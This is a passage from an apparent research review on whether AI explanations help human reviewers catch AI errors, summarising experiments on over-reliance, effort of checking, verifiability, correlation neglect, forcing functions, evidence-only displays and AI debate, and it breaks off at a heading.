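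The composition of the review sets helps explain why. The AI was less confident about 25 of the 50 reviews in each set. These included seven of its eight mistakes, but it was right about the other 18. Someone who became generally more sceptical of those 25 recommendations would overturn more right answers than wrong ones. To benefit from the warning, people had to identify the seven mistakes, and the highlighted words may not have helped them do so.

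Cohen and colleagues later reused the human-written explanations of the logic questions, and people scored much lower with them than with ChatGPT-5's text. The earlier failure to find a benefit may therefore be due more to those particular texts than to written explanations of logic questions in general. The two experiments also used different baselines, since Bansal and colleagues' comparison group saw the AI's confidence and Cohen and colleagues' saw only its answer.

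### Rules and predicted profits

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, compared decisions people made with no AI, with an AI prediction alone, and with a prediction and an explanation. The 300 participants judged either whether someone had a high income or whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each explanation was an if-then rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, regardless of the person's other details.

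On the income task, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without AI, whether they saw the prediction alone or with a rule. Accuracy did not differ significantly between these two displays (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither display detectably improved accuracy over no AI. Without the group that saw only the prediction, the researchers could easily have credited the explanations with an improvement on the income task that people might have achieved just by seeing the prediction.

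The experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues makes a large benefit unlikely but could have missed a useful small one. They designed it to detect a medium-sized effect, with 50 people in each group. Given how much participants' scores varied, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about four percentage points. They nevertheless say that low statistical power does not explain the missing benefit.

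The rules also did not increase agreement with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People took little extra time when shown the rules, so they may have barely read them. But in Marusich and colleagues' later experiment, GPT-4o's neutral explanations did increase agreement. This may be because prose attracts more attention than a rule, although the AI and other parts of the experiment had also changed.

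*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* describes a pilot study of a more practical kind of explanation. Its 121 participants decided whether to grant loans with AI advice that was right for 8 of 12 applications. One group saw only the advice, another also saw how important each input was to the model, and a third saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from refusing.

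| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | about 80% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Importance of each input | about 82% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published accuracy and over-reliance. Over-reliance was nearly nine points higher among people shown predicted outcomes than among those shown only advice, but the differences between the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Accuracy barely changed because people shown predicted outcomes also followed more of the right advice.

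The display of input importance could hardly have helped participants catch mistakes. The scores measured importance across the whole model, so they were the same for every applicant. A participant could learn that the model generally gave a lot of weight to credit scores, but not why it had refused a particular applicant. The similar rates of over-reliance in the first two rows are therefore weak evidence about explanations tailored to each case, such as SHAP values.

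Most of the extra agreement was with advice to refuse a loan. People followed this advice 80.6% of the time when they also saw a predicted loss, compared with 70.7% when they saw only the advice (p = 0.08 across the three groups). The researchers had expected this because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The pattern resembles the MIT Solve result, where written reasons moved screeners only towards rejection, but neither experiment shows that fear of loss was the cause.

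The "right" decisions in the loan pilot were estimates of which choice would pay more, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the other choice. The pilot's analysis also assumed that people's accuracy would fall in the middle of the range possible for a given agreement rate. Some of the pilot's researchers later worked with Schoeffer on the method that calculates the accuracy expected from agreeing at random. Applied to the pilot, that method gives about 59%. Participants averaged 66.1%, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they did no better than the AI, which was right 66.7% of the time.

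### What the pooled evidence adds

Few studies of explainable AI include experiments like these. A review by MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that only 126 of 18,254 papers on the subject, or 0.7%, tested their claims on people. The other papers may contain useful methods, but an organisation cannot learn from them whether its reviewers will catch more errors.

Two meta-analyses combine results from the wider research on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find, read and analyse newer studies of generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis.

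Both use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
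| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effects |
| Variation not due to sampling chance (I²), for the two comparisons in order | 93.8% and 97.7% | 92.9% and 93.8% |

On average, AI therefore helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied so much that neither average is a good prediction for a particular workplace. In the 2024 analysis, the variation depended partly on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54).

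Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is less than they would have scored by always accepting its advice. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and it implies that an explanation is unlikely to make up for a reviewer's lack of knowledge about the task.

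The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between systems with explanations and systems without them. It recommends that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. But the finding comes from comparing different experiments, whose tasks and participants also differed. It doesn't rule out that some explanations help while others do harm, and the analysis suggests that the effect may depend on the type of AI.

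In the 2026 analysis, by contrast, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because experiments with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The automated method adds some uncertainty, since they checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves.

Even if explanations caused those improvements, they may have done so only by making people follow a strong AI more often. Neither analysis separates right recommendations from wrong ones, so neither can show which explanations lead to productive overrides.

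### Formulas, highlights and prose

A formula is the most informative explanation in these experiments. Someone who sees "$350,000 per bathroom" can work out what the model would predict with one bathroom fewer, and can see that the version using only two facts ignores bedrooms. The formula is also the model's actual calculation, so it is necessarily faithful, which is one of the main arguments for interpretable models.

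But the reader has to do the arithmetic and notice what is missing, which becomes much harder as the formula grows. In the first two apartment experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw no formula, and their own price estimates were the least accurate of any group that had a model.

Highlighted words take much less effort to use, because the reader is already looking at the text. But they show only where the AI found its evidence, and they can discourage people from reading the rest. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a book review that the AI wrongly classed as positive. The review began with praise and ended with criticism, so a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop there.

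Prose is usually easier to read than a formula and can describe relationships the formula leaves out, such as a home having more bathrooms than bedrooms. It can just as easily describe three bathrooms as a luxury that justifies the price. Neither description shows how much the bathrooms contributed to the prediction, whereas the formula gives the exact amount.

The warning in the fourth apartment experiment was also prose, but it didn't explain or defend the model's prediction. It pointed out what was strange about the apartment and left people to decide what that meant for the price, which helped them correct the model. However, the researchers knew in advance which apartments were strange. A working system would have to detect unusual cases by itself, and reviewers might soon ignore its warnings if too many were false alarms.

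## Theories of when an explanation improves review

In the apartment experiments, a short warning about an odd layout helped people correct the model, but showing them the model's complete formula did not. The amount of information in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps. Researchers have proposed better guides, which can be tested against the experiments described so far.

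### Reasons that look different when the AI is wrong

A reviewer can learn from an explanation only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and its reasons look sound to a reviewer in 90% of right cases and 90% of wrong ones. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 900 come with sound-looking reasons, and 675 of those are right. That is still 75%, so judging the reasons has not helped the reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

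Suppose that 750 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are right, and that its reasons look sound for 90% of the right ones but only 50% of the wrong ones. The reasons then look sound for 675 right recommendations and 125 wrong ones, so the chance that the AI is right rises from 75% to about 84% when its reasons look sound. It falls to about 38% when they look unsound, which happens for 75 right recommendations and 125 wrong ones.

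The last column of this table gives the accuracy of a reviewer who makes yes-or-no decisions, has no other evidence, and overrides the AI whenever its reasons look unsound.

| AI accuracy | Reasons look sound when AI is right / wrong | Chance AI is right if reasons look sound | Chance AI is right if reasons look unsound | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% / 90% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
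| 75% | 90% / 50% | 84% | 38% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% / 50% | 94% | 64% | 86% |

In the first row, the reviewer loses five points by reading the reasons, because overriding in response to a meaningless sign overturns 75 right recommendations to correct 25 wrong ones. In the second row, the reviewer gains five points by doing the same thing. In the third, a flaw in the reasons is evidence against the recommendation, but it doesn't justify an override by itself. A flaw alone is insufficient whenever this AI is right more than about 83% of the time. The reviewer would need another ground for doubt, such as a fact missing from the file.

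*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of any piece of information as how much it would reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. Its marginal value is the value of everything the person would know with it, minus the value of what they knew already. The marginal value can be close to zero for an accurate AI that repeats what a doctor has noticed. It can also exceed the value of the AI's information on its own, since two findings together may justify treating a rare disease when neither would separately.

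The same subtraction works for reasons added to a verdict. A reviewer who used the reasons perfectly could never do worse with them, because the reviewer could always ignore them. If reviewers decide worse with reasons than without, they must be misusing the reasons or spending time on them that they needed for something else.

The melanoma experiment by Xu and colleagues supports only half of this account. As predicted, GPT-4V's reasons, which could sound sensible whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, did not make the public better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. The account also predicts that people who learn nothing from an explanation will follow the AI no more than before, but these people followed it considerably more, apparently because they took the text as evidence. Someone who believes that the second row of the table applies, when the first one does, will feel 84%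 sure of recommendations that are right 75% of the time.

### The effort of checking

Even an explanation that exposes every error doesn't help someone who doesn't examine it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, though often an unconscious one. People can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and they weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

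The gain from checking depends on how often the AI is wrong. If a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI errs in one case in five, a perfect check is worth ten cents per case. If the AI errs in one case in 100, the same check is worth half a cent. A reviewer who stops checking a very accurate system may be acting sensibly for themselves, but the organisation or its customers may still want the check because they suffer most of the harm from a missed error.

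Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five online studies with 731 participants. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start of each maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right in 80% of mazes. Some participants also saw its route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake.

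| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze, and whether the route was visible | The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, with no clear effect in smaller ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Route highlighted on the maze or written out in words | Over-reliance was lower with highlighting in medium and large mazes |
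| 3 | 286, all but 31 from earlier studies | How obvious the AI's mistakes were | Over-reliance fell to zero with the most obvious display |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | The larger bonus reduced over-reliance |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People placed more value on explanations for hard mazes and on explanations that were easy to follow |

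The mazes ranged from 10 to 50 squares on each side. The highlighted route saves people a long search in a large maze but almost no effort in a small one, where finding the exit takes little more effort than following the route. In an exploratory analysis, the route also made people more accurate in the largest mazes.

The second study isolates the effort of checking particularly well. The written version gave the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right, up", which readers had to match to the maze. Both versions contained the same evidence of a mistake, but the written one took far more work to use. It did not reduce over-reliance compared with the AI's suggestion alone, whatever the size of the maze.

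In the third study, the most obvious display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this display, each with three wrong suggestions. A larger obstacle to using the idea is that a system able to mark where its route becomes impossible could usually find a better one. The result shows that people reject a mistake when it is plain to see, but most real systems cannot identify their own mistakes.

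For the fifth study, the researchers adapted a method that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort. Without a separate measure of effort, the theory is hard to refute, because its defenders could blame almost any explanation's failure on the effort it required. For example, the apartment formula made the charge for an extra bathroom easy to see, yet people who saw the formula corrected the model less. A defender could reply that the arithmetic was still too much work for participants on a flat fee.

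Vasconcelos and colleagues use the theory to explain why earlier experiments found so little benefit from explanations. Reading an explanation of a text can take as long as reading the text, and adding up a meal's ingredients is about as hard as judging the meal from its photograph. The MIT Solve rationales fit this pattern, since they were too long to save screeners much effort.

But the effort of reading does not explain why Solve's narratives increased agreement with subjective rejections. Screeners who found the text too long to check could have skipped it and followed the verdict as often as people who saw no text, which is roughly what happened with the written directions. Unlike the directions, the narratives contained an argument, and this persuasive content probably had an effect of its own.

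### Answers that a reviewer can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. A description of how the AI reasoned does not necessarily do that.

An explanation can prove an answer without being faithful to the process that produced it. If a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, even if the AI guessed the exit first and drew the route afterwards. The apartment formula, by contrast, describes the model's calculation exactly, but a buyer who understands it still has to find out whether the apartment is worth the price.

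Checking an explanation's claims is enough to check the answer only if nothing outside the explanation could change the answer. This is true of solving a maze but rarely of assessing a job application.

Fok and Weld are therefore pessimistic. They argue that in most tasks the AI's answer is hard to verify, whatever kind of explanation it gives. A lender, for example, cannot verify today that an applicant will repay in three years. The income and school experiments by Marusich and colleagues fit this view, since participants could not look up the stranger's salary or the student's result, and no style of explanation detectably improved their accuracy.

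Solve's applications allow a more detailed test, because screeners could look for evidence of a prototype but had no comparable way to confirm that an application was too weak to merit a reviewer's time. When the AI rejected an application, adding a narrative raised agreement if the criterion was subjective but changed it very little if the criterion was objective. This is the expected result if people judge an argument by its persuasiveness when they cannot check it. The evidence is limited because it covers few applications and screeners could already see from the verdict alone which criterion to check.

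For an explanation to improve review, it is not enough that the task allows verification, since people scored much higher on logic questions with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with human-written ones. The answers were equally verifiable in principle, so the explanations must have differed in how much they helped readers verify them. Verifiability seems to limit how much an explanation can help, and the effort of checking helps determine how much of that benefit people get.

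The difficulty of verification also affects what counts as a reviewer's failure. Fok and Weld distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was a sensible policy. Suppose a loan officer knows nothing unusual about an applicant and accepts the advice of a system that is right 95% of the time. If the advice is wrong, the officer has over-relied by the first standard but acted reasonably by the second. Most experiments use the first standard, so they count some errors as reviewer failures even though nobody in the reviewer's position could have caught them.

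### A reviewer with limited attention

In *Beyond the Black Box* (*Management Science*), Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt build a mathematical model that combines the value of an explanation with the effort of checking. A reviewer chooses between two answers with advice from a machine that may be good or bad. A good machine is always right, and a bad one is no better than a coin toss. The reviewer knows how likely the machine is to be good, but not whether it is.

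The explanation is a sign of the machine's quality. Its "explainability" is the probability that the sign is correct, which ranges from 50%, where it reveals nothing, to 100%. After reading the explanation, the reviewer can investigate the case personally, but attention takes effort. The reviewer stops once sure enough, and does not investigate at all if the advice and explanation already provide that much certainty. A busier or more tired reviewer settles for less certainty.

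The table applies the paper's formulas to an invented case. The two answers start out equally likely, and the machine has a 50% chance of being good, so its advice is right 75% of the time. The reviewer stops at 90% certainty.

| Chance that the explanation identifies the machine's quality | Right decisions per 1,000 | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Effort, compared with no explanation |
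|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 81 | 19 | 100% |
| 70% | 900 | 81 | 19 | 89% |
| 90% | 925 | 53 | 22 | 77% |
| 100% | 950 | 25 | 25 | 78% |

With a 70% explanation, a good sign raises the reviewer's confidence in the advice from 75% to 85%, and a bad sign lowers it to 65%. Neither reaches 90%, so the reviewer investigates in both cases and ends up equally accurate, and the explanation only saves some work. With a 90% explanation, a good sign raises confidence to 95%, and the reviewer accepts the advice at once. A bad sign lowers it to 55%, which makes the reviewer more likely to catch wrong advice but also more likely to reject right advice.

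*Beyond the Black Box* predicts that, in general, weak explanations save effort without changing decisions, while stronger ones improve accuracy by reducing over-reliance, though they also increase under-reliance. It predicts a larger effect when the reviewer's attention is more limited, the task is sufficiently complex or the stakes are lower.

Strong explanations can also increase the total effort of a review when the reviewer is short of time, the task is complex and the machine's reliability is in doubt. A rushed reviewer might have glanced at a recommendation without an explanation and accepted it, but a warning sign in the explanation gives them reason to investigate. An organisation would most want explanations to help under these conditions.

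Experiments with written explanations have mostly not found the predicted fall in over-reliance and rise in under-reliance. On average, explanations led people in the melanoma and used-car experiments to accept more of both right and wrong advice, while on the logic questions people accepted wrong advice less often and also rejected right advice less often.

The likely reason is that the reviewer in the model knows exactly how reliable the explanation is. A language model that defends every verdict produces a good sign every time, so the sign carries no information. Suppose the reviewer in the table treats it as 90% reliable anyway. They will feel 95% sure, accept all the advice without investigating, and be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% if they had seen only the verdict. In the model, narratives can therefore do serious damage when the reviewer misjudges their reliability.

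### Evidence counted twice

Reviewers can also misjudge how much of the AI's evidence is new. Suppose a screener notices a thin budget, and the AI then recommends rejection because of the same budget. The screener may take this as independent confirmation and become more certain, although the case against the application is no stronger. Psychologists call this mistake correlation neglect.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, describe what a person and an AI know as collections of cues, or separate pieces of evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person then combines the two bodies of evidence:

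combined evidence = w₁ × own evidence + w₂ × AI's evidence

Evidence for one answer is positive and evidence for the other is negative, so the sign of the total determines the decision. An ideal reasoner adjusts the weights for overlap. Someone who completely neglects overlap sets w₁ to 1 and w₂ to their level of trust in the AI, even if the AI adds nothing new. A trust level of 1 means the person neither discounts the AI nor gives it extra weight.

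For a person who counts shared evidence twice, a weak AI can do harm once the overlap exceeds 1 minus half the trust level. That threshold is 50% with full trust and 75% with a trust level of 0.5, so some distrust protects such people. As the AI improves, its new evidence starts to outweigh the double counting, and the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. Eventually the AI becomes so accurate that the person's imperfect weighting makes the team worse than the AI alone.

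Double counting does fairly little harm in this model. If a person is right 76.0% of the time, an AI is right 69.1% of the time, and their overlap is 90%, the formula puts the team's accuracy at 75.3% when the person ignores the overlap and 76.1% when they allow for it. With full trust, double counting can never leave someone more than about 1.4 points below their accuracy alone. Something else must explain a loss like the 11 points that hospital clinicians lost with a deliberately biased model.

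Kong and colleagues tested the framework on ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions before and after consulting a language model. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 85.1%, below the 88.4% the model scored alone. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as the 78.7% that model scored alone.

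Workers did not completely ignore the overlap, but it was so small (about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's) that the data could not show how well they allowed for it. The clearer problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence an estimated 29% of the ideal weight.

That estimate may overstate workers' distrust. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly over up to 50 attempts, but a worker saw only its response in one conversation. A worker who couldn't tell that GPT-4o was almost always right on a particular question had good reason to hesitate. Still, workers followed GPT-4o in only 70% of disagreements, while a simulated rule that followed it in 92% raised accuracy by 2.6 points.

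With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues suggest this was because the workers could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only the workers' confidence and the model's past accuracy. If so, reading what a weak AI writes can help people catch its mistakes. This remains an inference because the researchers did not give anyone Llama's answers without the text.

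The framework does not directly compare bare verdicts with narratives, because Kong and colleagues assume that an answer, a probability and a written explanation all convey the same information. In practice, a narrative could let the screener who reads about the thin budget see that the AI has repeated a point they already knew, which the word "reject" alone would not show. Seeing this overlap could also lead people to discount an AI that repeats their own mistake. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a related remedy for radiologists who treat the AI's agreement as confirmation of their wrong diagnosis. The software could show how uncertain the AI is and prompt them to look for other evidence.

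In the hiring experiment with Gemini, participants who read the AI's reasons gave too little weight to evidence that only they had. This mistake differs from double counting, which gives too much weight to shared evidence.

### Why readers overestimate what they have learned

Readers often have to judge an explanation by how much they feel they have understood, and that feeling can be wrong. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower, because writing had exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People were much less overconfident about facts such as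 capital cities and about the plots of films.

One cause they suggest is that people mistake seeing a device's parts for knowing how it works. A rationale on a screen may have a similar effect, since a reviewer can follow every sentence without being able to say what would have changed the verdict. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a comparable illusion with feature-based explanations. Non-technical users studied SHAP values for individual predictions, then felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

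Processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information, can make a claim seem true as well as familiar. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. Wording can have the same effect. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated sayings as more accurate when they rhymed. The advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how it was phrased.

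Language models write fluently whether or not the verdict is right, so fluency is almost no evidence that a particular recommendation is correct. If readers trust fluent advice more anyway, they will follow both right and wrong advice more often, as the public did with photographs of moles. In the visual puzzles, explanations also made people slightly more confident but no more accurate. Fluency is a plausible cause of both results, but neither experiment isolated it by varying how easy the text was to read while keeping its content the same.

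Explanations that are easy to read can help reviewers. People found ChatGPT-5's explanations of logic questions the clearest, and those explanations also helped them most. Clear prose makes an argument easier to check, but it also makes readers less inclined to check it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the argument contains anything the reader can check.

Removing the illusion of understanding would not be enough to make people good reviewers. In the first apartment experiment, the people who could best predict the model followed its worst mistake more closely than people who had never seen its formula.

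## Experiments on how and when explanations are shown

Besides showing a recommendation with or without a paragraph of reasons, organisations can ask reviewers for their own answer first, present arguments for both outcomes, or show the evidence without a recommendation. Researchers have tested all of these designs. Some led people to follow wrong advice less often or taught them more about the task, but several took more time, annoyed people or left accuracy unchanged.

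### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A loan officer normally sees the application and the AI's recommendation together. In the simplest alternative, the officer reads the application and records a decision before seeing what the AI recommends and why, and can then change the decision. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think when they might otherwise just agree.

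In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared three of these measures with showing the recommendation and explanation immediately. One asked people to decide first, another gave them the AI's help only on request, and the third made them wait for it. The measures reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. Overall accuracy did not improve, so people must have made more mistakes elsewhere, most likely by rejecting more correct advice. Results from the physicians in the skin-disease experiment by Xu and colleagues also give some support, though weaker, for deciding first.

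If reviewers have to decide first, they must work through every case, including the many that the AI gets right, which removes much of the time saving that made the system attractive. Encouraging reviewers to question the AI takes less time. *The Power of Disagreement* describes a field experiment with a lender on the conditions under which people disagree with an algorithm at the right time. According to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), an interview with the researcher Tian Lu, loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. This is encouraging because the participants were doing their real job. But an instruction to be critical could become less effective once a reviewer has seen the AI be right many times in a row.

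### Explaining the reader's likely mistake

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's choice without addressing the option the reader had in mind. A doctor who was about to prescribe one drug learns why the AI recommends another, but not what is wrong with the first. A contrastive explanation compares the two.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. The ordinary display recommended pilates and explained how it suited her fitness, goals and preference for indoor group activities. In the contrastive display, participants first read that many people would choose resistance training, then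 saw the recommendation of pilates with an explanation that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

The researchers trained a model to predict what people would choose, using answers from online workers who had no help. They trained a second model on an exercise scientist's judgments and used it to find where the two exercises differed in suitability. GPT-4 then turned those differences into prose. This left little room for GPT-4 to invent reasons, because the other models had already determined both options and the points of comparison.

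Participants answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned display, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. Some participants saw no AI, and others chose an exercise and then read a comparison between their choice and the AI's.

| Display | Correct with this display | Wrong AI advice followed | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 31% | – | 32% |
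| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the participant's own earlier choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Comparing the AI's recommendation with a likely human choice taught people more than giving ordinary reasons did (p = 0.02). The eight-point advantage is less than half a question on a five-question test, and the researchers measured it only minutes after the lesson. The gain still matters for oversight because people who understand a task better have more chance of spotting a bad recommendation. The larger advantage over the group without AI is less reliable because the researchers removed participants who scored below 20% only from the AI groups, which probably made those groups look better.

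None of the comparisons helped people catch the AI's mistakes during the task. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. This is partly because the researchers designed the AI's errors so that it suggested the wrong answer people were most likely to choose and compared it with a wrong answer they were less likely to choose. Participants therefore could not find the right answer by carefully weighing the two options on the screen. Some participants would also have made the same mistake without the AI, so the 58% in the table overstates how many it misled.

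The result for people who chose first is more surprising, because earlier experiments had found that making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the comparison was more persuasive because it argued directly against the person's own answer. If they are right, asking people for an initial judgment gives little protection when they then read a well-written argument against it. These participants also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who read a comparison before deciding. Employees who receive a critique after every decision may well feel the same.

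### Evidence without a recommendation

A more drastic way to keep people from deferring to AI recommendations is to remove the recommendations. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach, which he called evaluative AI. The system would highlight the most plausible options, such as two possible diagnoses, and show evidence for and against each one when the user asked. The user would have to weigh the evidence because there would be no recommendation to accept.

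*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this proposal on 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four real people, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants could earn up to £6 for accurate estimates.

One group saw only a recommendation, given as a probability. Another saw the arguments for and against a high income side by side, as bar charts of SHAP values with text written by GPT-4o below. A third saw both the probability and the arguments. The evaluative AI group had two buttons, one to reveal the evidence for a high income and one for the evidence against it.

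The table gives the average Brier score, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% that someone earns more than the median scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178 on the 20 people from whom the researcher drew each participant's four people.

| Display | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per case |
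|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The bare recommendation did best and evaluative AI did worst, but the five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.154 after a correction for multiple tests). Adding evidence to the recommendation raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.028 (95% interval roughly −0.005 to 0.061, calculated from the published figures). The experiment therefore gives no sign that the evidence helped, and people clearly took longer when they had it. Participants did not report that any display was significantly more demanding.

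The poor score for evaluative AI is probably partly due to chance. Participants in that group could read everything, as the evidence-only group did, or ignore the buttons and work unaided. A mixture of the two should have scored between 0.185 and 0.200. With only four cases per person, an unlucky draw of cases or participants could have pushed the score higher.

About 63% of that group opened both sets of evidence for all four people. The rest skipped at least some of it, even though they earned money for accuracy. When Kornowicz asked participants how they had made their decisions, 92% of the group without AI mentioned at least one fact about the people they had judged, compared with 55% of the evaluative AI group. He suggests that people had left some of the thinking to the AI, even though it had not recommended a conclusion. They may also have mentioned fewer facts because they used their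 written answers to describe the AI.

An experiment by Le and colleagues, also from 2024, found the opposite. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six facts. They made better decisions when shown evidence for several options than when given a recommendation, and took no longer. Some of the evidence was on the screen from the start, which may have encouraged people to engage with it. Miller intended the proposal for professionals making rare, important decisions, but neither experiment tested it on them. A doctor deciding which of several diseases a patient has may benefit more from organised evidence than a volunteer guessing a stranger's income.

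Organisations can also simplify the recommendation. In a randomised experiment by Ruru Hoong and colleagues, some loan specialists saw the AI's exact risk score, while others saw a coarser version, divided into categories at a threshold the researchers had derived from theory. The coarser version led to better decisions than either the exact score or no AI.

### One adviser or two

Readers given a list of evidence have to work out how strong each point is. In a debate, two AI systems take on that job by arguing for different answers and attacking each other's case, and a person judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read but the debaters could quote. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

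Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the other half. Judges did better with the debate. A single adviser can leave out the passage that defeats its argument, but an opponent with access to the same story can quote it. This makes a debate useful to a reviewer who lacks the time or means to check the source.

The comparison favors debate, however, because an adviser who is right half the time is no more accurate than a coin toss. In a workplace, an AI's recommendation is usually good evidence for the side it recommends. If a lender's system is right 95% of the time, presenting both sides as equals would withhold that evidence from reviewers, who would do worse than the system if they judged as well as the people in the story experiment. Debate makes the most sense where the AI is often wrong, or for the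 cases it is least certain about.

Research on fact-checking also supports this. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to follow a language model's wrong verdicts when it gave evidence both for and against a claim. Their own contrastive explanations showed two options but argued for only one, and did not change over-reliance. Showing an alternative may do little unless the explanation also makes a good case for it. ChatGPT-5's explanations of the logic questions, which discussed all four answers, are consistent with this idea.

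### Tone

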